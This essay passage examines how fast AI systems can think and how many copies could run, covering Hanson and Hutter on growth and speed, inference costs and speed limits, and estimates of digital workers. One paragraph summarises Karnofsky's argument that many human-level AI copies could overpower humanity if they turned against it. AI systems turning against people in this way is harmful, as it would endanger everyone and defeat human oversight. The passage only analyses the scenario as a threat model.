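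His picture also fits very different speeds. If AI made research permanently ten times as fast, the curve would be ten times as steep, which most people would call a surge. If the speed-up itself kept growing, discoveries would come closer and closer together, and centuries of progress might fall within a single year. The discoveries would be the same either way, but the second case would come close to what Bostrom called verticality.

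### One jump in output, or faster growth

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the economist Hanson wrote that research on economic growth offered little support for a simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. A smarter or faster mind completes a calculation in less time, which makes some kinds of production cheaper and so causes a one-time jump in world output. This gives no reason to expect faster growth after the jump.

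Suppose cheap, fast thinking doubles what the world can produce, and the economy takes five years to make full use of it. If output would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, it grows by about 18 percent a year for those five years and then goes back to 3 percent. The world then stays about 23 years ahead of its old path. Growth measured in the third year would be near the top of the 10 to 20 percent range that Amodei thinks possible, and no one could tell from that figure alone whether it would last.

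Hanson also doubted that smarter minds would keep producing still smarter ones at an increasing rate. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less to productivity. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers much more capable, yet processors did not start improving any faster, because designing them became harder too.

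Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* gives the chip-maker Intel as an example. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. Naam expects digital minds to be "a big deal", but would not call their arrival a singularity.

In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson added two historical facts. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the speed of human brains stayed the same, and processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. He expected that to change within a few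 decades.

Finney's answer is somewhat persuasive, because Hanson's examples all involve computers that helped people with part of a job. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast machine that does half of a job can at most double the speed of the whole job. A human-level AI could do all the mental work, so the history of processors and growth is a poor guide to its effects.

Hanson granted that total computing power might be what counts. Even then, he expected the economy to double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. That would still be a sharp rise in growth, to about 41 percent a year, well over ten times the recent rate.

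Hanson also conceded that digital minds could cause spurts of growth, some from easy improvements to uploaded minds and others from removing the biological limits on how fast "human" capital can reproduce. With copying, the labour force could grow as fast as factories could build computers, and growth might stay high for as long as that continued, a possibility economists have since modelled formally. His case for a one-time jump is therefore much stronger for gains from speed than for gains from copying.

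In a 2008 article summarised in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), Hanson later took the possibility of much faster growth further by comparing past economic revolutions. World output doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought that if superhuman machines caused a similar change, the economy might double every month or even every week. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year.

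### Inside and outside a fast society

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power increases rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He also asked who would notice an explosion. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world, whom he called insiders, and ordinary people watching from the real world, whom he called outsiders.

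If the owners of the computers used extra power to speed up the whole simulated world, both minds and surroundings, the insiders would notice the change only if they could observe the outside world. Their thoughts and everything around them would speed up equally. At a thousand times human speed, an outsider's one-minute remark would last almost 17 hours for the insiders. Outsiders would seem slower to them, but no less intelligent. If the speed kept rising steeply enough, the insiders could live through an infinite amount of time while a finite amount passed outside. That would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, although the insiders would experience only ordinary progress. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably prevent such a singularity.

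Outsiders could at first record the fast society and study the recordings in slow motion. They would soon fall behind, since at a thousandfold speed one hour of events takes about six weeks to watch at a human pace. Hutter thought their recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and they could then measure only coarse statistical properties. What they did pick up might look like noise, because a society that stored information efficiently would compress it, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. They would know that something very fast was happening but could not recognise it as an explosion of intelligence.

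Vinge had noticed part of this in the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues. He wrote that sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but that the outside world would still see a form of superhumanity. People living through Hall's redated curve would be in the same position as Hutter's insiders. Discoveries would come at the usual intervals for them and seem early only to outsiders.

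Owners could instead use the extra computing power to add more minds at the old speed. A larger society might produce more inventions a year, but no individual would become more intelligent beyond some limit. Hutter also doubted that the society, regarded as a single mind, would grow more intelligent without limit. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he saw no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

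Unlike the insiders, a human-level AI working in the real world would speed up while its surroundings did not. Hutter thought this could amount to a real gain in intelligence. A mind that runs faster than its environment has more time to consider each observation, so it should make better decisions. If a laboratory takes a day to run an experiment, a scientist who thinks a thousand times as fast has the equivalent of 24,000 hours to interpret the last result and plan the next test. Such a scientist would still have to wait for each result, as More said, but would probably need fewer experiments.

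Speed does not always lead to better decisions. Hutter noted that if two programs give the same answers, the quicker one is not obviously more intelligent. He thought people were more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can pinpoint why. More time doesn't help a noughts and crosses player who already knows the perfect strategy, but it can keep improving a chess program's moves because chess is too complex for any existing computer to work out perfect play. Hutter suspected that how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information is also limited. Past that limit, the fast scientist would learn more from one new measurement than from another thousand hours of thought.

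## How much faster an AI can think, and at what price

Bostrom compared nerve cells with processors and found the processors ten million times as fast, and Kuipers put the speed advantage of electronics at between a million and a hundred million times. Today's AI systems have a far smaller advantage over people. In August 2026, OpenAI's fastest service for a large, highly capable model produced text a few hundred times as fast as a good typist. Models also finish whole tasks faster than people, but by a much smaller factor.

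### Firing rates and clock rates

The ten-million-fold ratio doesn't carry over to thought, because a chip needs so many ticks for each step in a large network.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. One token therefore takes about 98 billion operations. A processor that did one operation at each tick of a 2 GHz clock would need about 49 seconds per token.

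AI chips get around this by doing hundreds of thousands of operations at every tick. They get most of their power from working in parallel, as the brain does, and much less from their clock rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produces 78 tokens a second, or one every 13 milliseconds. A nerve cell at its top rate can fire two or three times in that interval, but most fire far less often. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex at a few firings a second, so a typical cell there would probably not fire at all while the model produced a token.

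This comparison shows only that the ratio of clock rates is no guide to how fast a model thinks. It doesn't show that the model thinks at a human pace, because nobody knows how much human thought a token corresponds to. A model's output speed and the time it takes to finish a job are better evidence.

### Why a language model has a speed limit

A model has to produce its tokens one after another, and for each one the chip must fetch the weights from its memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how these facts limit speed and what it costs to push against the limit. In the simplest case, a single chip serves several users at once:

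time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, b is the number of users, B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time the chip spends reading weights, and the right-hand term is the time it spends on arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so only the larger term counts.

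Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes from memory and does about a thousand trillion operations a second. If one chip could hold all the weights, reading them would take 42 milliseconds per token, which would limit the output to 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user would take 0.14 milliseconds per token, so the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

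Serving more users fills that idle time. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to every user's text, so in this ideal case about 300 people could share the chip without slowing one another down. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $24 for one user alone, or 8 cents for each of 300 users. With more than 300, everyone would wait longer and the cost would stop falling. Real savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, while perfect sharing would have cut it by a factor of 6.

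A provider can give each user faster output by splitting the weights among several chips, so that each chip has less to read. The chips must then combine their partial results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires about 320 exchanges. Each exchange adds a delay that grows with the number of chips. In Erdil's simplified model, the highest speed is 234 tokens a second, on 26 chips. Those chips spend 1.6 milliseconds per token reading weights and 2.6 milliseconds waiting for one another. With a hundred chips, the same formula gives only 162 tokens a second, because the extra waiting outweighs the time saved on reading.

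These delays limit how much speed money can buy. Without them, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed with each doubling of the cost per token. The exchanges also make faster output more expensive, because chips shared by more users have to pass more data between them for each token. A provider who wants fast output therefore serves fewer users at once, and each of them pays more.

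Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model a hundred times as large runs at about a tenth of the speed. Google's measurements on three versions of its PaLM model fit this well. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. The rule holds for models that use all their weights for every token. Designs like DeepSeek's, which use only a few percent of their weights for each token, lose less speed as they grow. Even so, if human-level AI needs much larger models than today's, it will lose some speed unless the hardware improves to match.

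One way around the limit of generating one token at a time is to have a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. This method gives the final text the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. In Erdil's calculations for a model with 405 billion weights, drafting doubled the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raised the cost by only 12 percent.

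Long trains of thought are harder to speed up. A model keeps a numerical record of the text so far and rereads it for every new token. Users can share the model's weights, but each needs a separate record. With Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the record for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, and with more than seven such users the chips spend longer reading records than weights. Reading one record costs at least $6 per million new tokens, however many people share the machine. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, so better design can reduce the problem. But an AI that works on one problem for weeks will have a lot to reread, unless it condenses its earlier work into notes.

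### Speeds and prices in 2026

Most of the strongest models run at 50 to 80 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, which Anthropic released in September, at 62. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, runs at 53, and its fast mode runs about 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

The extra charge for speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Willison (2026) noted that it ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for its newest model, lists a speed-up of up to 2.5 times for only twice the price, $80 instead of $40. If Fable 5.2 runs at about the speed of its predecessor, an hour of nonstop output costs around $9 in standard mode. At the full fast-mode speed, an hour costs around $45 and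 yields 2.5 times as much text.

Specialised chips increase speed much more. Standard AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory beside the processor. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into many chips, and puts a faster kind of memory on the processor itself. AI Central's *Cerebras* reports that this memory is roughly a thousand times as fast for individual look-ups, though it takes up far more space and costs far more per gigabyte. In August, OpenAI began a limited preview of Ultrafast, a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on these processors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the model's standard speed. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

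A thousandfold increase in the rate at which chips can read memory therefore produced roughly a tenfold increase in speed. Erdil's model predicts this kind of shortfall, because speed rises with only about the cube root of that rate. Chips from another company, Groq, could read memory 24 times as fast as the H100 but served models only two to three times as fast.

Smaller models are already faster than Ultrafast. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a light coding model, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. Speed also depends heavily on the system running the model. In *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?*, Narahari (2026) cites tests in which the same 31-billion-weight model ran at 870 tokens a second on one system and 3,431 on another.

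It is hard to say how much faster large models will get. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by only about 25 percent at a given cost, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take ten generations. Ultrafast achieved a larger gain in one step by changing the type of chip. The essayist Gwern lists further options in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, including shorter reasoning, programming languages designed for AI, and chips with a model's weights wired permanently into the circuits. A model on Cerebras hardware completed a small programming task in 1.5 seconds, and Gwern would not be surprised if all these changes together cut that to 10 milliseconds, a further 150-fold gain. His estimate is a guess about a short task, and some of the changes would require a simpler model.

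### From tokens to finished work

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so 62 tokens a second comes to about 2,800 words a minute. Zheng and Meister give 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a comfortable spoken presentation. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

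| Service | Words a minute | Multiple of typing speed | Multiple of speaking speed | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 2,800 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 5,900 | 50 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 34,000 | 280 | 210 | 140 |

The multiples for writing compare a model with a typist copying a manuscript. They understate the model's speed advantage because people compose original reports much more slowly than they copy. But a model also writes out a great deal of reasoning that never appears in its answer, and ignoring this overstates its advantage.

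On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 198 seconds to begin an answer at its highest effort setting. At 62 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 9,000 words of reasoning. A 500-word answer would then take another 11 seconds. The total is about three and a half minutes, or an average of 144 words of answer a minute, which is slower than a person could read them aloud. On Ultrafast, the reasoning and answer together would take 17 seconds.

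Newer models sometimes generate more text than older ones on the same tasks. The software company Firecrawl notes that Claude Fable 5.1 used 140 million tokens on a set of tests that Fable 5 had completed with 83 million. At the same output speed, the newer model would take about 1.7 times as long. Longer reasoning is one way to get better answers, so part of the progress in ability has made models slower.

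A person would also think before writing, and might need an hour to produce those 500 words. The fairest comparison is the time each takes to finish the same task. The most direct evidence is METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. That speedup is far below the multiples in the table, but it understates what today's hardware can do, since most users run models at standard speed.

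Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, averaging 41.5 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model ranked just below it scores 62, but takes 14 minutes and costs $4 per task. Since the three extra points take almost three times as long and cost more than six times as much, any speed quoted for an AI needs to come with a statement of how good the work must be.

These costs suggest that speed is affordable where the model can do the job. At $26.54 for 41.5 minutes, Fable 5.2 costs about $38 an hour to run. If it worked four times as fast as a person, each hour of human work it replaced would cost about $10, or $20 in fast mode, which doubles the price. Both figures are below a software engineer's pay in the United States, though failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results would add to them. Buyers seem to value speed highly. Erdil found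 that providers' choices in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to about the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed made a token worth eight times as much.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister give another measure of how slow people are. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a typist at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

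People process information slowly even when they don't have to move, so movement doesn't seem to be what limits them. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. It has 43 billion billion possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, which works out at 12 bits a second. The rate was 18 bits a second for memorising the order of a deck of cards, 10 for playing the computer game StarCraft and about 7 for Tetris. Other methods give higher figures for language, 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, partly because they make less allowance for how predictable language is.

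The estimate counts only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist who presses the same key slightly harder conveys nothing more. Some neuroscientists object that this leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In a published comment that Xie and Alanwar discuss, he and his colleague Pruszynski argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the control of movement. Their objection matters a great deal for robots but much less for office work or research.

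Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that people absorb much more than they are aware of. They answered with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that most lines were close to vertical took only about two bits of information. Zheng and Meister also noted that people seem to pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

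By the typist's method, Claude Fable 5.1 produces about 230 bits a second and GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast about 2,800. Zheng and Meister expected machines to reach thousands of bits a second, and imagined engineers one day redesigning roads for vehicles that think that fast. But the two models' figures count their reasoning as finished output. If only the 500-word answer counts, Fable 5.2's output falls to about 12 bits a second, close to the human figure.

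That coincidence is weak evidence of who thinks faster. Someone who spends an hour writing 500 words produces less than one bit a second, yet the hour may be well spent. The 10-bit figure is a limit on how quickly people can take in information and act on it, not a measure of how much work their brains do in between. Zheng and Meister point out that a single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. But the limit means people can't keep up with a fast AI. To follow Fable 5.1's reasoning as it appeared, a person would have to read at 12 times the normal rate.

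### Problems whose steps must come in order

Much AI work already consists of steps that must be done in order. A coding agent inspects a program, plans a change, makes it and tests it, and can't revise the change until it has seen the test results. OpenAI reported that with Ultrafast, research teams that used to run experiments overnight and look at the results the next morning could complete several rounds within a working day.

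Speed can also make up for a lack of intelligence in a contest. Gwern's example is a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without any strategy, because its camera detects the opponent's move as it forms and the hand responds in time. In financial trading, a firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profitable trades.

The step-by-step problem discussed earlier would take one person a working year, or 2,000 hours. A model that could solve it and worked four times as fast as a person would need 500 hours, or three weeks without a break. If the model's output became 14 times as fast and nothing else slowed it down, it would finish in 36 hours.

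Usually, something other than output speed also holds up the job. *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs*, a chip-software company's account of its own system, acknowledges that agents sometimes spend most of their time waiting for tests to run and web pages to load. If such waits take up only a tenth of the 500 hours, then by Amdahl's law a 14-fold increase in output speed makes the whole job about six times as fast, and it takes three and a half days. Even a million-fold increase would leave 50 hours of waiting.

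Even finishing a year's work in three and a half days would be about 24 times as fast as a person working without a break, which falls within Amodei's range of 10 to 100. A mathematician with such a machine could have the result of a year-long line of argument by the end of the week, then start on the problem it opened up. At Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold speed, the year's work would take two hours, but only if the time spent waiting shrank as well.

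## How many copies could run

Copying a model's weights takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies chips and memory and uses electricity. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how much computing power the owner can get and how much each copy needs.

### From training to running

Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Train once, deploy many* (2025) that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model.

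Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run in this way. *Counting AGIs*, an analysis from late 2024, sets out his steps. He estimated that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the machines did about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He also estimated that the model has 500 billion weights, so writing one token takes about 10¹² operations and the machines could write 3 million tokens a second. If a copy at human pace writes ten tokens a second, the machines could run 300,000 copies.

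The number is so large because training takes an enormous amount of text. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one, since training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. Davidson's figures imply about ten trillion tokens of training text. Machines that processed that much in 115 days of training could write about thirty trillion tokens in the next 115, which is the same 3 million a second. Model size makes no difference, because a larger model slows training and writing equally. Davidson assumed that each generation would learn from ten times as much text as the last, so he expected 3 million copies of the next generation and 30 million of the one after.

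In practice the machines would produce less than this, because chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Ten tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, is also a guess at how fast humans think.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky arrived at a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if they turned against it, because there would be so many of them. He assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and reasoned as follows:

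1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounded to 300 million.
5. The developer could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

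Karnofsky based both inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used brains and other biological benchmarks to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. For running the AI, he assumed a tenth of the computation in her central estimate. For training it, he assumed ten times her central estimate of the computation that would be available in 2036. One of her methods implied roughly a 30 percent chance that this would be enough. To keep the example concrete, he treated the report as predicting a single AI from a single training run, but he noted that it was meant to set bounds.

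Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Since copies need no rest, 317 million of them at human speed would do the work of about 1.4 billion full-time workers. Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow as they earned money to rent more machines and found ways to run on less computation.

Karnofsky's estimate that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second still looks reasonable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does about 98 billion operations per token and writes 78 tokens a second, or 7.6 × 10¹² operations a second, a thirteenth of his figure. But it ties up several times more hardware than that suggests, because the processors have to wait for data from memory, so 10¹⁴ is about right or somewhat high for a model of this kind.

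The result is so large because the scenario assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations. If training a human-level AI took only 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of a large training run in 2025, the same division would give 32,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky pointed out that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later. By the same reasoning, they would be smaller if it arrived earlier, unless the developer had much more hardware than it used for training. In 2021, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³⁰ operations would have cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. His scenario therefore needs much cheaper chips. *Counting AGIs* projected that electricity supply would allow training runs of 10³⁰ operations from about 2034.

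Critics of the essay also asked what anyone could do with so many new workers in their first year. Somebody would have to decide what each should do and in what order, and new products would still need prototypes, trials and approval. Rival governments might claim much of the hardware for military work. These objections concern how useful the copies would be, not how many could run.

### When better answers take more computation

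The number of copies that could run is uncertain because it depends on how much computation each copy uses to reason. Since OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, developers have improved results by having models write out much more reasoning before they answer. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, using ten times as much computation on a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much in the first stage of training. The gains often level off after computation per task has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

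Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that if developers reach human level by using a hundred times as much computation on each task, the same machines can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, and Davidson's 300,000 would become 3,000. Developers could instead run the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei's copies, which run at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then run at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

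Ord thought the first human-level systems might for a time cost more than the people they could replace. That would interrupt the process Karnofsky described, in which copies earn enough to pay for more copies. Policymakers could see such a system demonstrated, and safety researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the economy.

The extra cost would vary with the task. A larger model makes every answer more expensive, while longer reasoning raises the cost only of the questions it is used on. An owner can spend a thousand times as much on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question. The first human-level AI might therefore be cheap to run for routine office work but very expensive for research, and whether a singularity happens depends mostly on research.

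### The price of an hour's work

Ord then looked for evidence on prices. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compares models by their hourly cost, meaning the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need for it. If it costs $20 for a model to do a task that takes a person two hours, the model's hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

Using a chart from METR, Ord found the task length at which each model was cheapest by this measure. At those lengths, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Each model cost far more near the limit of its ability, because it used many more tokens for a small gain. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's rose to $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could complete half the time. GPT-5 cost about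 $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

At that limit half the attempts fail, so a successful hour of o3's work would cost at least $700. But Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated their prices from an older model's prices. He also had data on only a few models, and thought there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising.

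More recent figures fall between his extremes. By the last section's estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $10 for each hour of human work it replaces if it works four times as fast as a person. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth of users each used $23,000 or more a day in October.

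The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, for each researcher every day. At a median cost of $2,400, that is roughly $53 per hour of running time. The true average is probably higher, because this figure divides a median cost by what appears to be an average number of hours, and a few very heavy users raise the average. If the agents work four times as fast as people, the work a person does in an hour costs about $13. If they also succeed only 46 percent of the time, as they did on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, it costs about $29, not counting the cost of checking the results.

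The price of any given level of performance is falling rapidly, which counts against Ord's worry. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that the price has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

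Ord and Epoch can both be right, because a developer may need ever more computation to set a new record while the cost of matching last year's record falls sharply. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Buyers have been moving towards such models. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), requests to its large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November, compared with 1.4-fold for requests to all models.

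If the first human-level AI cost a hundred times too much, a thirteenfold yearly fall in cost would remove the excess in less than two years, and a fivefold fall in just under three. But costs may fall more slowly than that. Developers often cut them by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that heavily distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Some models may also be too small for strong general ability, however well developers train them.

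### Counting digital workers

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI estimated how much work existing hardware could do by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's machines produce with the tokens a person would need for a day's work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts with the hardware they thought served users, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They assumed that these chips ran at 5 to 30 percent of their maximum arithmetic speed, which gave about 10²⁵ operations a day. If GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the machines could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message traffic suggested about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

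Tokens can be converted into workers using either the speed of human thought or the number of tokens an AI needs to do a person's work. By one estimate, people think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a METR task that takes a person an hour, so a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

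Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent chance that the true number lay between 400,000 and about 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies, but less than 0.2 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so these workers could not have done the whole jobs of 7 million employees.

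A comparison with the brain gives a much lower number. If a human mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cotra's central estimate for running an AI, OpenAI's machines could run about 116,000 copies, roughly a sixtieth of the 7 million estimated from finished tasks. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴, they could run 1.2 million. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, so the method based on finished tasks is the better guide, at least for tasks that models can already finish.

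A great deal of AI hardware lies outside OpenAI and the other leading companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The owner of a human-level AI could try to rent it, but *Counting AGIs* predicted that rivals would compete for it and governments would restrict access for security reasons.

Epoch's newer estimate covers a much larger stock of hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) concludes that the machines now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Memory is the limit in this estimate, because each running agent has to store its own record of the text so far. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they use the best models, and billions if they use efficient open ones. Running nonstop at human speed, the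 33 to 171 million agents would do the work of between 145 and 750 million full-time employees, though again only for work that the agents can do.

The supply of copies also grows as software improves. OpenAI said in September that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026). At that saving, the same budget pays for 25 percent more copies. This is a small example of the process Karnofsky expected, in which AIs make it possible to run more AIs.

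### Forty billion dollars' worth of thought

The number of copies can also be estimated from prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Suppose a company with a human-level AI spent that much each year only on running it. The table divides $40 billion by several prices for an hour of human work, and then by a working year of 2,000 hours.

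| Cost of one human-equivalent hour | Hours bought in a year | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (Grok 4 at its cheapest) | 100 billion | 50 million |
| $10 (Claude Fable 5.2, if four times as fast as a person) | 4 billion | 2 million |
| $120 (a human software engineer) | 333 million | 167,000 |
| $350 (o3 at its limit) | 114 million | 57,000 |

The lowest cost assumption gives 50 million workers, almost 900 times as many as the 57,000 under the highest. Fifty million workers would be more than five times the world's nine million full-time researchers, while 57,000 would add less than 1 percent to them. A company that owned its machines would get somewhat more workers than the table shows, because list prices include the seller's profit.

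The bottom row probably better describes the first human-level AI working on research problems. The 40-cent price applies to the tasks that suited an older model best, while a system that had only just reached human level would be working at its limit. But the bottom row would soon be out of date if prices kept falling. If they fell thirteenfold each year, $350 would become $27 after one year and about $2 after two. The same budget would then pay for almost ten million workers, more than all of today's researchers. If prices fell fivefold each year, reaching nine million workers would take a little over three years.

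Budgets and hardware are growing as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running efficiency improves about tenfold each year and that the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would multiply what they call the AI population by 25 each year. At that rate, 57,000 workers would become nine million in about 19 months. An expensive start would give the world a year or several years to prepare, but copies would stay scarce only if the trends in price and hardware broke down.

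### Why copies make training worth buying

Patel points out that a firm could afford very deep training for a worker it can copy. If training a model to the level of a leading specialist in tax law costs $100 million, that is $1,000 per copy when spread over 100,000 copies.

Erdil and Besiroglu turned this into a simple formula:

output = constant × I × Tᶜ

Here, I is the computation used to run the model, T is the computation used to train it, and c measures how well training can replace running. If c is 1, ten times as much training lets the model do the same work with a tenth of the running computation. Their earlier research suggested a value around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

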